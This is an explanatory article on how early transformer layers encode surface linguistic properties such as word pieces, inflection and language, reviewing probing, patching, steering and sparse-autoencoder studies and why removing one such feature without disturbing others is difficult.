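# Linguistic features in the early layers of transformers: how they are encoded, how they mix with other features, and why they are hard to remove one at a time

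## What is being located and what is being removed

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The network converts the text into long lists of numbers. From the first layers on, these numbers encode properties of the text's form, such as which word is at a given position, what letter it begins with, whether it has a plural ending, and which script and language it belongs to. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work internally, can find and alter many of these properties, but altering one without changing others is much harder.

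A company might run a support assistant for customers who write in English and French. If its staff can only check English, the company may want the model to stop writing French but still understand it. Whether a single adjustment can do this depends on where in the network French is represented, what else depends on that representation there, and what the company means by "stop".

### A short sentence on its way through the network

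Suppose a customer's message begins *Les chats dorment* ("the cats are sleeping"). Before the network runs, a separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Here it might produce *Les*, *chats*, *dor* and *ment*. The network receives only each token's number in the list, not its letters.

Each token's number selects one row of a large table. That row, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, is the token's embedding. It is also the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept for each token position, to which every layer adds its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation from there. Every layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward block (usually called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron).

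Attention moves information between positions. At the position of *ment*, each attention head computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the stream. A head that puts a high weight on *dor* can supply what later layers need to treat the two fragments as one verb. Researchers call this joining detokenization. In models that generate text, a position can't attend to later ones, so the vector at *Les* contains no information from the word for cats that follows it.

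The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in between are the neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe each neuron as a pattern detector with its own output vector. The better the stream matches the pattern, the more of that output vector the neuron adds to the stream.

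Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the whole passage as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer *k*. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at *ment* into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Sur* ("on") or a full stop might come out high.

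Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a layer cannot overwrite the embedding and can only cancel part of it by adding the opposite of that part. An edit to the stream at layer 3 also changes the input to every later layer, including layers unrelated to the purpose of the edit.

### Early, middle and late

There are no official boundaries between early, middle and late layers. Dividing the network into thirds gives layers 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12 in a 12-layer model such as BERT-base, the smaller version of Google's 2018 model BERT, which much of the older research examined. In a 32-layer model such as LLaMA3-8B, the thirds are roughly layers 1–10, 11–21 and 22–32.

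Published usage is looser than that. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) review over 150 studies in *A Primer in BERTology* and report wide agreement that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's "middle" layers. In the study they cite for the depth of syntax trees, this means layers 6–9 of BERT-base and 14–19 of the 24-layer BERT-large. Both ranges start at or above the halfway point. The same proportions in a 32-layer model would give about layers 16 to 25, well into the last third.

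"Early" can also be defined by what the layers do. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports experiments that delete or swap whole layers while the model runs, and uses them to propose four stages. The first is detokenization, and the second is "feature engineering", in which the model builds up a representation of each token from its context but makes little progress on predicting the next word. The last two stages promote likely next tokens and remove features that only add noise to the prediction. On this view, the early layers are those where the model is still assembling its input, however many there are. This definition is probably more useful for editing, though the stages are a hypothesis and the boundaries between them are not sharp.

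### Form, syntax and meaning

A surface linguistic property is a property of a text's form rather than its meaning. The surface properties of *chats* include its token identity, its first letter, its plural *-s*, its Latin script and its language, French. Another example is the past-tense *-ed* in *walked*. Syntax concerns how words are arranged, for instance that *chats* is the subject of *dorment* in *chats dorment*. The meaning of that phrase is that some animals are asleep.

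Token embeddings contain information about spelling, even though the network never receives letters. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained classifiers to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. The classifiers succeeded on a range of models, and also on Arabic, Devanagari and Cyrillic characters. They argue that this is partly because particular letters are associated with particular parts of speech, so an embedding that encodes grammar also carries some information about spelling.

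Inflection, the change in a word's form for number or tense, is hard to classify as either form or meaning. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) present ten tests for sentence representations. Their "surface" tests cover only how long a sentence is and which words it contains. They class tense and number as semantic, because a model that treats words as unanalysed units has to get them from what the sentence denotes, though they concede that the border between their syntactic and semantic tests is somewhat arbitrary. For editing, it makes more sense to class inflection as form, because an editor can point to a written ending. But the ending and its meaning usually occur together, since a sentence containing *cats* is usually about more than one cat.

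A sentence can also mark the same feature on several words. *Les chats dorment* marks the plural on the article, the noun and the verb. In 95.2% of the test sentences used by Conneau and colleagues, the tense of the main verb was also the majority tense of the whole sentence. Removing the plural at one position therefore leaves it at others, and a classifier that seems to detect the main verb's tense may be detecting the tense of a different verb.

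### The tools

Activations are the numbers a network computes for an input, and a feature is a property of the input that the model represents in them. Most standard tools assume that a feature is a direction in activation space, so moving a vector along that direction increases or decreases the property. Barez and colleagues call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. They find support for a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, and substantial evidence against the claim that all concepts are.

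A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To find "French", researchers collect vectors from French and English sentences and fit a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. High accuracy could just mean that the probe is good at memorising, so careful researchers retrain it on random labels assigned to the same words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. We would learn very little about the model from a probe that scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones. Even a selective probe shows only that the information can be extracted from the activations, and later layers may not use it.

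**Ablation** tests whether a model uses a particular neuron, direction or feature. Researchers set it to zero, or to its average value, and see what changes in the output. **Activation patching** is a gentler method that replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, researchers can run the model on *Les chats dorment* and on *The cats are sleeping*, copy an activation from the English run into the French one, and measure how far the scores move from French next words towards English ones. Both methods are interventions, so a change in the output is evidence that the altered part has a causal effect. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the part has no effect, because networks can often produce the same result in another way.

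A **steering vector** is a vector added to the activations to push the output towards or away from a property. The common recipe takes the average activation on English text, subtracts the average on French text, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{English}} - \bar h_{\text{French}})$$

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering needs no retraining, and Barez and colleagues report that it reliably shifts features such as refusals and style. They also call it brittle, because a vector found on one kind of text may fail on another, and one vector can move several features at once. The second problem arises because the vector includes every average difference between the French and English samples, including any in topic or politeness.

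Individual neurons make poor targets, because many are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated properties. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not gone through peer review, gives the example of a neuron that fires both for plural nouns and for comments in Python code. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a second network that rewrites each activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary *D*. In the standard form, training minimises

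$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises large totals in *z*, the list of how much of each dictionary direction to use, which pushes most of its entries to zero. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts that make it nonzero. If an entry is nonzero only on French text, setting it to zero seems like a clean way to remove French.

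### Three things that removal can mean

The company asked for the model to stop producing French. This is suppression, which means that the property no longer appears in the output but information about it remains inside the model. To test for suppression, the company can send the model French messages and count how many of the answers are in French.

A stronger demand is that the model stop *using* the property, so that its output no longer depends on whether the text is French. Patching can test this by swapping the French component in and out and checking that the output doesn't change. Meeting this demand would be a mistake for the company. *Chats* and *pain* are also English words, so the network needs some record that the text is French to read them as "cats" and "bread". An edit that cut off every use of that record would damage the understanding the company wanted to keep. The danger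 is practical, since the 2026 survey of language abilities cites work in which switching off a small set of neurons selectively impaired comprehension or generation in one language.

The most demanding version of removal requires that no classifier of any kind could recover the information from the activations. One probe cannot verify this, since, in a warning Rogers and colleagues relay, a probe's failure to find a pattern does not guarantee its absence. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, examined four models of around seven billion parameters and found that a linear classifier could not extract letters from their token embeddings. A small nonlinear network trained on the same embeddings predicted the first letter with over 80% accuracy in three of the four. Linear erasure, which means changing activations so that no linear probe can predict a property from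 them, would have changed those embeddings little, even though they contained information about the first letter.

A more basic obstacle to removing language is that the tokens themselves are evidence of it. The token *Les*, for example, strongly suggests French. A classifier that can recover which tokens the customer typed can also recover the language, so removing the language completely from the first layers would mean removing the words. In later layers, once the network represents that the message is about sleeping cats, it might no longer need a record of the message's language.

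These demands don't quite form a hierarchy in which meeting one means meeting all those below it. A model that answered every message in French, whatever language the message was in, would make no use of the input language, yet its output would always be in French. Conversely, activations often hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. An experiment that reports a successful "removal" therefore has to be judged by the test it used.

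The company's model encodes "French" early because the tokens reveal the language, and the early layers use it to determine whether "chat" means a cat or a conversation. If the property shares directions or neurons with other information in those layers, an edit there can disturb that information too, and the effects will carry into every later layer. An edit near the output would disturb less of the model's processing of the text, but most of the network would already have used the French. If a model encodes a property early and mixes it with others, can anyone remove that property without the rest, and if so, at what depth, with which tool, and in which of the three senses?

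## How the first layers assemble tokens into words

Tokenizers split text according to how often strings of letters occur, so tokens often don't line up with words. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of *Harvard*, which is one token after a space but otherwise becomes *Har* and *vard*. Neither piece means much by itself. Researchers named the step that joins them detokenization in 2022. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), they had found neurons that responded to *Libertarian*, which their model received as *Libert* and *arian*.

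In simplified form, the process for *Harvard* goes like this. At the position of *vard*, the residual stream starts out as the embedding of *vard*, with nothing in it about the token before. In one of the first layers, an attention head at that position puts a high weight on *Har* and adds a vector derived from it to the stream. The stream now records both that the current token is *vard* and that *Har* came just before. An MLP neuron can respond to the combination if it weighs both facts and has a negative bias, a constant that it adds to its input. With made-up numbers, the neuron's input could be

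$$z = [\text{previous token is } \textit{Har}] + [\text{current token is } \textit{vard}] - 1.5$$

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. If both are true, *z* is 0.5 and the neuron fires. If only one is true, *z* is −0.5 and the neuron stays nearly silent. When it fires, it adds its output vector to the stream at *vard*. With enough such neurons, the vector at that position comes to represent the university instead of the fragment.

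The model has to assemble a word at its last token, because a token like *Har* could begin either *Harvard* or *Harris*.

### How attention finds the other piece

Kamoda and colleagues worked out how attention does this from the weights of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and ran the model on text mainly to check their results. The vector that enters GPT-2's first layer is the sum of a token embedding *e* and a position embedding *p*, which the model learns for each place in the text. Leaving out rescaling, the score that decides how much an attention head at position *i* draws on position *j* is

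$$s_{ij} = (e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top + b\,(e_j + p_j)^\top$$

The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are fixed once training ends. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, and anyone with the weights can compute each of them separately.

The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ depends only on which two tokens are involved, so the researchers could calculate it for every pair in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With *iens* as the current token, head 7's two highest scores went to *sap* and then *Al*, which give *sapiens* and *Aliens*. In head 4, the top match for *tarian* was *Liber*. For *Jackson*, head 7 gave high scores to *Peter*, *Jesse* and *Michael*, so the same mechanism works for names as well as split words. Kamoda and colleagues then compared the scores with how often each pair occurs in a large sample of web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88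 and head 1 averaged 0.40. Head 1 scores highest when the earlier token is identical to the current one, so it doesn't link different pieces of a word such as *sap* and *iens*.

Two more terms depend only on position. One, $b\,p_j^\top$, rises steadily along the text, which favours recent tokens because a head can't attend to later ones. The other, $p_i W p_j^\top$, rises and falls in waves but also favours nearby tokens. Together they concentrate attention on the last few positions. On real text, head 7 behaved as these two terms predict. Head 1 did not, and the researchers attributed this to its strong preference for identical tokens.

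This covers one layer of one small model, and part of it is specific to GPT-2, since newer models such as Llama 3 have no *b*. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a token that is already a whole word doesn't need joining to the tokens before it, so something should switch the mechanism off there. They leave how and where this happens to future work. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) observed the pattern such a switch would produce. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a split word attends to the preceding tokens more than a single-token word does, and in later layers it attends to them less.

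### What attention passes on, and what the MLP does with it

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to separate the two jobs. They took English words that Llama 2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, normally receives as one token, and split them into smaller tokens. They then compared the vector at the last piece, near the end of the network, with the model's vector for the intact word. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity varied widely between splits. *Po* + *or* scored 0.91 against *poor*, but *err* + *or* scored only 0.48 against *error*.

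Both splits end in *or*, so any difference between them has to come from the first piece, through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at *or* from the *poor* run into the *error* run and measured how far the result moved towards *poor*. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying in the second layer (their "Layer 1", counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap. Copying had no effect in the first layer and very little in later layers. A similar swap between ordinary phrases such as *the cat* and *a cat* closed only about 6%, so the effect is mostly specific to split words.

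The result was reversed for pairs that share their first piece, such as *fo* + *lder*, which works well, and *fo* + *od*, which works badly. Copying the second layer's attention output between runs on such pairs closed 1% of the gap, while copying its MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies the identity of the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Three heads account for most of the effect, but their signal is weak. The vectors they write have an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word.

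Researchers disagree about whether the MLP looks the word up or builds it. Kaplan and colleagues describe an "inner lexicon". For 85% of the words they tested, they found an MLP output that promoted the word in layers before the word became readable at the last piece. When Busigin and Pinter turned off the second layer's MLP output at the last piece, similarity to the intact word fell from 0.95 to 0.78. As they restored the output, similarity recovered smoothly. They think this rules out an MLP that fetches a stored entry. That conclusion seems too strong, since restoring half of a fetched vector would also give an intermediate result.

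The two accounts are also closer than they sound, because in both of them a word has no single entry that an editor could delete. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors contribute to one word and that a model may store the same word in more than one layer.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested how complete the assembled word is. They took words that have their own token, split them at random, for example *cats* into *ca* and *ts*, and looked for the vocabulary embedding closest to the vector at the last piece. At layer 15 of Llama 2-7B, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80% of the time, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. When they introduced typos instead, about 40% matched. Words without their own token have no vocabulary embedding to match, so the researchers inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt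 that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, though it had never received such vectors as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

These depths are compatible with assembly in the second layer because the experiments measure different things. Patching finds where the decisive information arrives. The tests by Kaplan and colleagues succeed only once the vector can stand in for a word at the input, which takes several more layers.

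*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that as words form in the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the last positions of multi-token words and named entities lose information about the individual tokens. One example is *northeastern*, which Llama 2 receives as *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the loss must come from outputs that cancel or outweigh the original embeddings. However, Llama 2 could often write out a multi-token word from the last token's vector alone, so the token information was still recoverable from the word's identity and had not been erased in the strictest sense.

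### How many layers it takes

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, but the depth varied. Models with rotary position encoding, which builds relative distance into the attention scores, took one to five layers to assemble a word. Models with learned position embeddings, such as GPT-2, took five to ten. Words split into more tokens need more layers, and the tokens in between pass information along. A third token adds about three layers, and each further token adds less than one.

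*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* tests the whole network more crudely, by deleting one layer or swapping two neighbouring ones. Without any retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. The middle layers mattered least, and swapping them did less harm than deleting them. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic and left the models with probability spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI, but not in GPT-2. In an earlier deletion experiment, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other had a nearly imperceptible effect.

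The four stages of inference are an interpretation of this pattern, supported by other measurements. During detokenization, attention heads put more of their weight on the previous five tokens than in later stages. During feature engineering, probes become much more accurate. About halfway through the layers, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, and the model's provisional next-token prediction starts to approach the final one. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* calls this stage prediction ensembling, because many neurons contribute to one prediction. In GPT-2 XL, a probe on a group of these neurons predicted an *-ing* ending better than a probe on any single one. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the probability of tokens outnumber those that raise it.

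The deletion results are weak evidence for detokenization in particular. In Pythia, attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first layer's MLP receives only the current token and can't combine it with a neighbour. Deleting the first layer may be disastrous because every later layer depends on its output. Deleting the second layer does less harm than one might expect if joining starts there, as it does in Llama 2, but an average over ordinary text would hide damage to split words because many English words are single tokens.

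The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested more directly how much the early layers rely on nearby tokens. They took passages from a large text collection, cut each down to its last few tokens, and compared the residual stream at the final token with and without the missing context. With five tokens left, the two versions were much more alike in early layers than in later ones. The similarity fell gradually over layers 0 to 10 and then levelled off. The two versions differed somewhat even in the early layers, so some information from further back reaches those layers.

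After the first layer, word fragments and less common words depended almost entirely on the last ten tokens. Punctuation depended a good deal more on earlier text, and common words such as *and* and *the* somewhat more. The team at Google DeepMind guesses that fragments have to go through detokenization before the model can do much else with them. If so, the early vector at a French fragment mostly reflects the fragment and its neighbours, and only slightly reflects the language of the whole document.

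### Neurons that serve many phrases

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for MLP neurons that detect combinations of tokens. Their method, sparse probing, trains a classifier that can use at most *k* neurons, so setting *k* = 1 identifies the single most informative neuron. They chose 21 compound terms whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as *prime factors* and *social security*. A good detector had to activate on the full term but not when either word appeared with a different word.

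Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model responded to *factors* after *prime*, and also to *International Coven*. In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to the letters *he* in German words beginning with *Schönhe*, so a researcher who looked only at those 20 would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

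A model can identify a phrase by summing several neurons that each respond to other inputs too. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on *social security* and mostly don't fire when only one of its words is present. No single neuron identifies the phrase, because each also fires on other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but those inputs differ from neuron to neuron. If each neuron's activation were 3 for *social security* and 5 for some unrelated phrase of its own, the sum would be 9 for *social security* and about 5 for any of the others. In the real model, the sum of the three activations separated *social security* almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

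Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-token phrase can end at a given position, so the model never has to represent *social security* and *prime factors* there at once. They are also easy to detect sharply, since a phrase is either present or absent. The weights are further evidence for this arrangement. A neuron that should respond only to a full combination needs large input weights and a large negative bias, like the −1.5 in the *Harvard* example. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. However, all their models came from one family, and they examined only a few phrases closely.

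### More dedicated neurons further in

The same researchers found a different kind of neuron, mostly in the middle layers. These context neurons respond to a property of a whole passage, such as being in French, being code in the programming language Go, or coming from the US Patent Office. One fires on the word *return* only when the surrounding code is Go, although many programming languages use that word. This suggests that context neurons help the model distinguish between uses of the same token.

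Setting a context neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting text of the relevant kind and barely affected its predictions on other text. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing one neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) on French sequences by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase was only 0.2%. Zeroing a single neuron in the larger model is therefore selective but has little effect, possibly because other neurons perform much of the same function.

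The word "clean" needs some caution, because the French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, and Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is hard to rule out other, rare features that a neuron responds to. Still, switching off such a neuron is much more likely to affect only French than switching off a neuron in the second layer.

### What an early edit would disturb

Switching off the three neurons that detect *social security* would weaken the signal for every other phrase they help to detect, and it might not even remove *social security*. When Gurnee and colleagues ranked neurons by how well they identified the compound terms, between one and five usually stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also did well. Removing a surface property shared by thousands of words, such as the plural, would probably involve far more of these neurons and therefore affect far more unrelated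 phrases.

An early edit can also interfere with a word while the model is still assembling it. When Busigin and Pinter split *advanced* into *ad* and *vanced*, the model made nearly the same predictions as for the intact word. When they split it into *advance* and *d*, assembly failed, and the model predicted *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*. Since the signal from the earlier piece is so faint, an edit to the first layers could plausibly cause similar failures in words it wasn't meant to change. In *Les chats dorment*, an edit to suppress French would reach *ment*, which is also the ending of *payment*, before the model had finished joining it to *dor*.

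## Which linguistic properties can be read at which layer

Once the early layers have combined a word's tokens, the vector at its last token represents the whole word. The word's spelling, plural ending and meaning may each be easier to read from that vector at some layers than at others. Researchers track these changes by training a separate probe on each layer.

### Training a probe and scoring it

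To look for the plural, researchers run the model on sentences in which linguists have labelled the form of every word, and they save the residual stream at each word. For one layer, the saved vectors become the rows of a matrix *X*. The labels become a second matrix *Y*, which has one column per class and a 1 in the column of the correct class. Training the probe means finding a matrix *W* that brings *XW* as close as possible to *Y*. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

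$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small number, 0.01 in their study. The λ term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of the training words. To classify a new word, the probe multiplies the word's vector by *W* and picks the class with the highest result. Its accuracy is the share of test words it classifies correctly. The researchers repeat this at each layer with a new *W* and plot accuracy against depth.

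Accuracy alone is misleading because many of the test words also appear in the training data. The English data in this study contain 54,816 words of running text but only 11,720 different word forms, so the average form occurs almost five times. A probe that can distinguish *cats* from other words can label it plural because *cats* was plural in the training data, without using any signal that *cats* shares with *dogs*.

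The random-label control, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, shows how much of the accuracy comes from this. Each word form keeps its random class at every occurrence, so a probe can only learn the classes word by word. Selectivity at layer ℓ is then

$$\text{Sel}_\ell = \text{Acc}_\ell^{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_\ell^{\text{control}}$$

In Pythia-6.9B, the control reveals a change across the network that accuracy on the real labels alone would miss. At the start of the network, Li and Subramani's probe identified English inflections with an accuracy of 0.942, but an identical probe learned the random labels with an accuracy of 0.925, so selectivity was only 0.017. At the last layer, accuracy on the real labels was almost the same, 0.953, while accuracy on the random labels had dropped to 0.469.

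### The slogan about BERT

The best-known claim about depth is that BERT's lower layers capture surface features, its middle layers syntax, and its upper layers semantics. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reached this conclusion in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (2019) by applying the ten tests of Conneau and colleagues to each layer. Tenney, Das and Pavlick made a similar claim the same year in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. The title refers to older language software, which tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom.

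Later work supports some of this. Rogers and colleagues cite a finding that information about linear word order declines around layer 4 of BERT-base, while information about hierarchical structure increases. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Of the probing studies it covers, 56 report where probes worked best, most often in the middle layers. These studies usually describe syntax as encoded more strongly in those layers, but not exclusively there.

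The weakest part of the slogan is the claim that the upper layers encode semantic features. Rogers and colleagues objected that the semantic results did not fit it. One problem is that the tests classify tense and number as semantic. If inflection is classified as form instead, a probe that reads tense well in the upper layers is detecting a surface property there.

The evidence is also narrow. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results that Graichen and colleagues collected, and 69% of the articles cover only English. Models that generate text may be organised differently. Li and Subramani cite a study that found syntactic structure in the first third of GPT-2's layers and found inflection harder to read than syntax. This is nearly the reverse of the slogan.

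### Word identity fades, but not completely

Li and Subramani's study is the broadest test of the claim that surface properties can be read in the lower layers. They probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama-3.1-8B, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. One probe predicted each word's lexeme, or base form, which is the same for *walk* and *walked*. Another predicted its inflection, such as plural, past tense or superlative.

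In English, the linear lexeme probe's accuracy started between 0.83 and 0.98, depending on the model, and fell with depth. It fell most steeply in BERT-style models such as DeBERTa-v3-Large, where it dropped from 0.91 to 0.31. The decline was much smaller in large generative models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy went from 0.86 to 0.75. Even 0.31 is far above chance, because the probe chooses among thousands of lexemes.

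The other languages complicate the idea that word identity is available from the start. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a multilingual model from Alibaba. The first four numeric columns give the accuracy of the linear lexeme probe at different depths. The fifth gives the ratio of word forms to lexemes in the data.

| Language | Start | 25% | 50% | End | Forms per lexeme | Selectivity at 50% |
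|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| German | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| English | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| French | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| Russian | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 2.9 | 0.22 |
| Turkish | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 3.1 | 0.00 |

In Russian, accuracy triples over the first quarter of the network. This is probably due to detokenization, since Li and Subramani read each word from its last token. Two other results fit this explanation. In every language except English, the initial accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was within 0.001 of the larger version's, as expected if only the identity of the last token mattered. And a small model trained only on Russian, which probably splits fewer Russian words, started at an accuracy of 0.90.

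Li and Subramani write that probe accuracy for word identity drops most in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. Their tables don't support this for the linear probe, whose final accuracy in Turkish is between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model. Only their nonlinear probes end near 0.25, and they start at around 0.5. In Qwen2.5-7B, linear probe accuracy falls more in German than in Turkish, so the claim that word identity fades fastest in Turkish looks doubtful.

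Li and Subramani describe the selectivity of the lexeme probes as close to zero, and even the highest values in their tables are only about 0.2. They conclude that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations and not from lexical structure. The last two columns of the table suggest that selectivity can be low even if the early layers do encode words. A probe can only beat the control if several forms share a lexeme and their representations have something in common. In Chinese, almost every word form is its own lexeme, so learning lexemes is nearly the same task as learning random labels, and selectivity has to be close to zero whatever the model encodes. Selectivity rises with the number of forms per lexeme from German to Russian, but Turkish breaks the pattern, possibly because its data set is by far the smallest.

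A low score here therefore means that the probe recognises individual written forms, with little evidence of anything that links *walk* to *walked*. That is the relevant finding for someone who wants to remove surface information, because the written form is what they want to remove.

Li and Subramani also trained small nonlinear networks as probes, to see whether word identity disappears or just becomes harder for a linear probe to read. Halfway up BERT-base, the nonlinear probe scored 0.81 and the linear one 0.67, so some of the apparent loss is a change in how the model encodes the word. But the nonlinear probe's selectivity was lower, at 0.07 compared with 0.13, and they suspect much of its advantage came from memorising.

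Models seem to learn this fading during training. In Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, which have public training checkpoints, lexeme accuracy was higher at early checkpoints than at later ones. The residual stream probably helps some word identity survive, since layers only add to the stream. In the middle layers, probes on attention outputs alone predicted the lexeme with an accuracy of only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the full stream.

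### Inflection is readable almost everywhere

Inflection shows no such decline. In English, the linear probe's accuracy stayed between 0.90 and 0.98 at every depth in every model in Li and Subramani's tables. Accuracy in the other languages was mostly above 0.9 after the first layers, though Turkish was usually somewhat lower, at 0.8 to 0.9. Inflection was also readable early in training, and accuracy barely changed after that.

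The probes did worst on rare categories, which the averages don't show. Across the layers of BERT-base, the linear probe found 98% of English plurals but only 76% of superlatives. The high accuracy in Chinese means little, since Chinese words hardly inflect. The Chinese test set contained only three plurals, and for one model the probe misclassified all three at every layer.

Selectivity for inflection was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which is good evidence of a signal that many words share, but at the very start of the network the English figures were only 0.02 to 0.35. As in Pythia, most of the later increase came from falling accuracy on random labels. The probe became worse at telling individual words apart, which also lowered the lexeme scores, while its accuracy on inflection improved little. In the first layers, a probe that predicts "plural" may therefore rely largely on the identity of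 individual words such as *cats*, and a direction taken from that probe could contain a good deal of information about those words.

Russian is an exception. At the start of Qwen2.5-7B, the inflection probe already scored 0.85, with a selectivity of 0.52, while the lexeme probe scored only 0.32. Presumably this is because the last token of a split Russian word is often its ending, so the vector at that token initially contains the ending but not the stem. Detokenization then puts both into the same vector.

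### Two studies from 2026

Both of these results are about single words in one kind of setup. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) examined whether the setup affects where in a model a property seems to be. They probed ten models with up to 32 billion parameters for 58 psycholinguistic features, such as how positive a word feels, how concrete it is, or how quickly readers recognise it. Most of these features were measured in experiments with people, but they also include word frequency, which the researchers counted from text.

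They obtained each word's vector in three ways: by giving the model the word alone, by placing it in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and by averaging its vectors from 50 sentences found on the web. This choice mattered about as much as the choice of model. Vectors from words in context gave higher selectivity for every feature and much flatter profiles, with 80–90% of the peak selectivity available across large parts of the network. Words on their own gave more uneven profiles that peaked later. A researcher who used only isolated words could report that a feature is encoded in a particular layer when context would have made it readable in almost any layer.

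One result did survive the change of method. To compare features, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated a centre of mass for each:

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_\ell (\ell/L)\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

where *L* is the number of layers and $\Delta_\ell$ is how far selectivity at layer ℓ exceeds its lowest value in any layer. Frequency and similar lexical properties had an early centre, and emotional and sensory properties a later one. The ranking was similar across models, and especially among models of the same type.

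This supports a weak form of the old slogan, but the formula can't show whether a feature is confined to particular layers. If a feature has a selectivity of 0.52 in one layer and 0.50 in all the others, subtracting the lowest value leaves only that one layer. The centre of mass then lies exactly there, although 96% of the signal is available in every other layer. The features tested are also not quite the ones at issue here. The study included frequency, which is loosely a property of a word's form, but not spelling, script or inflection.

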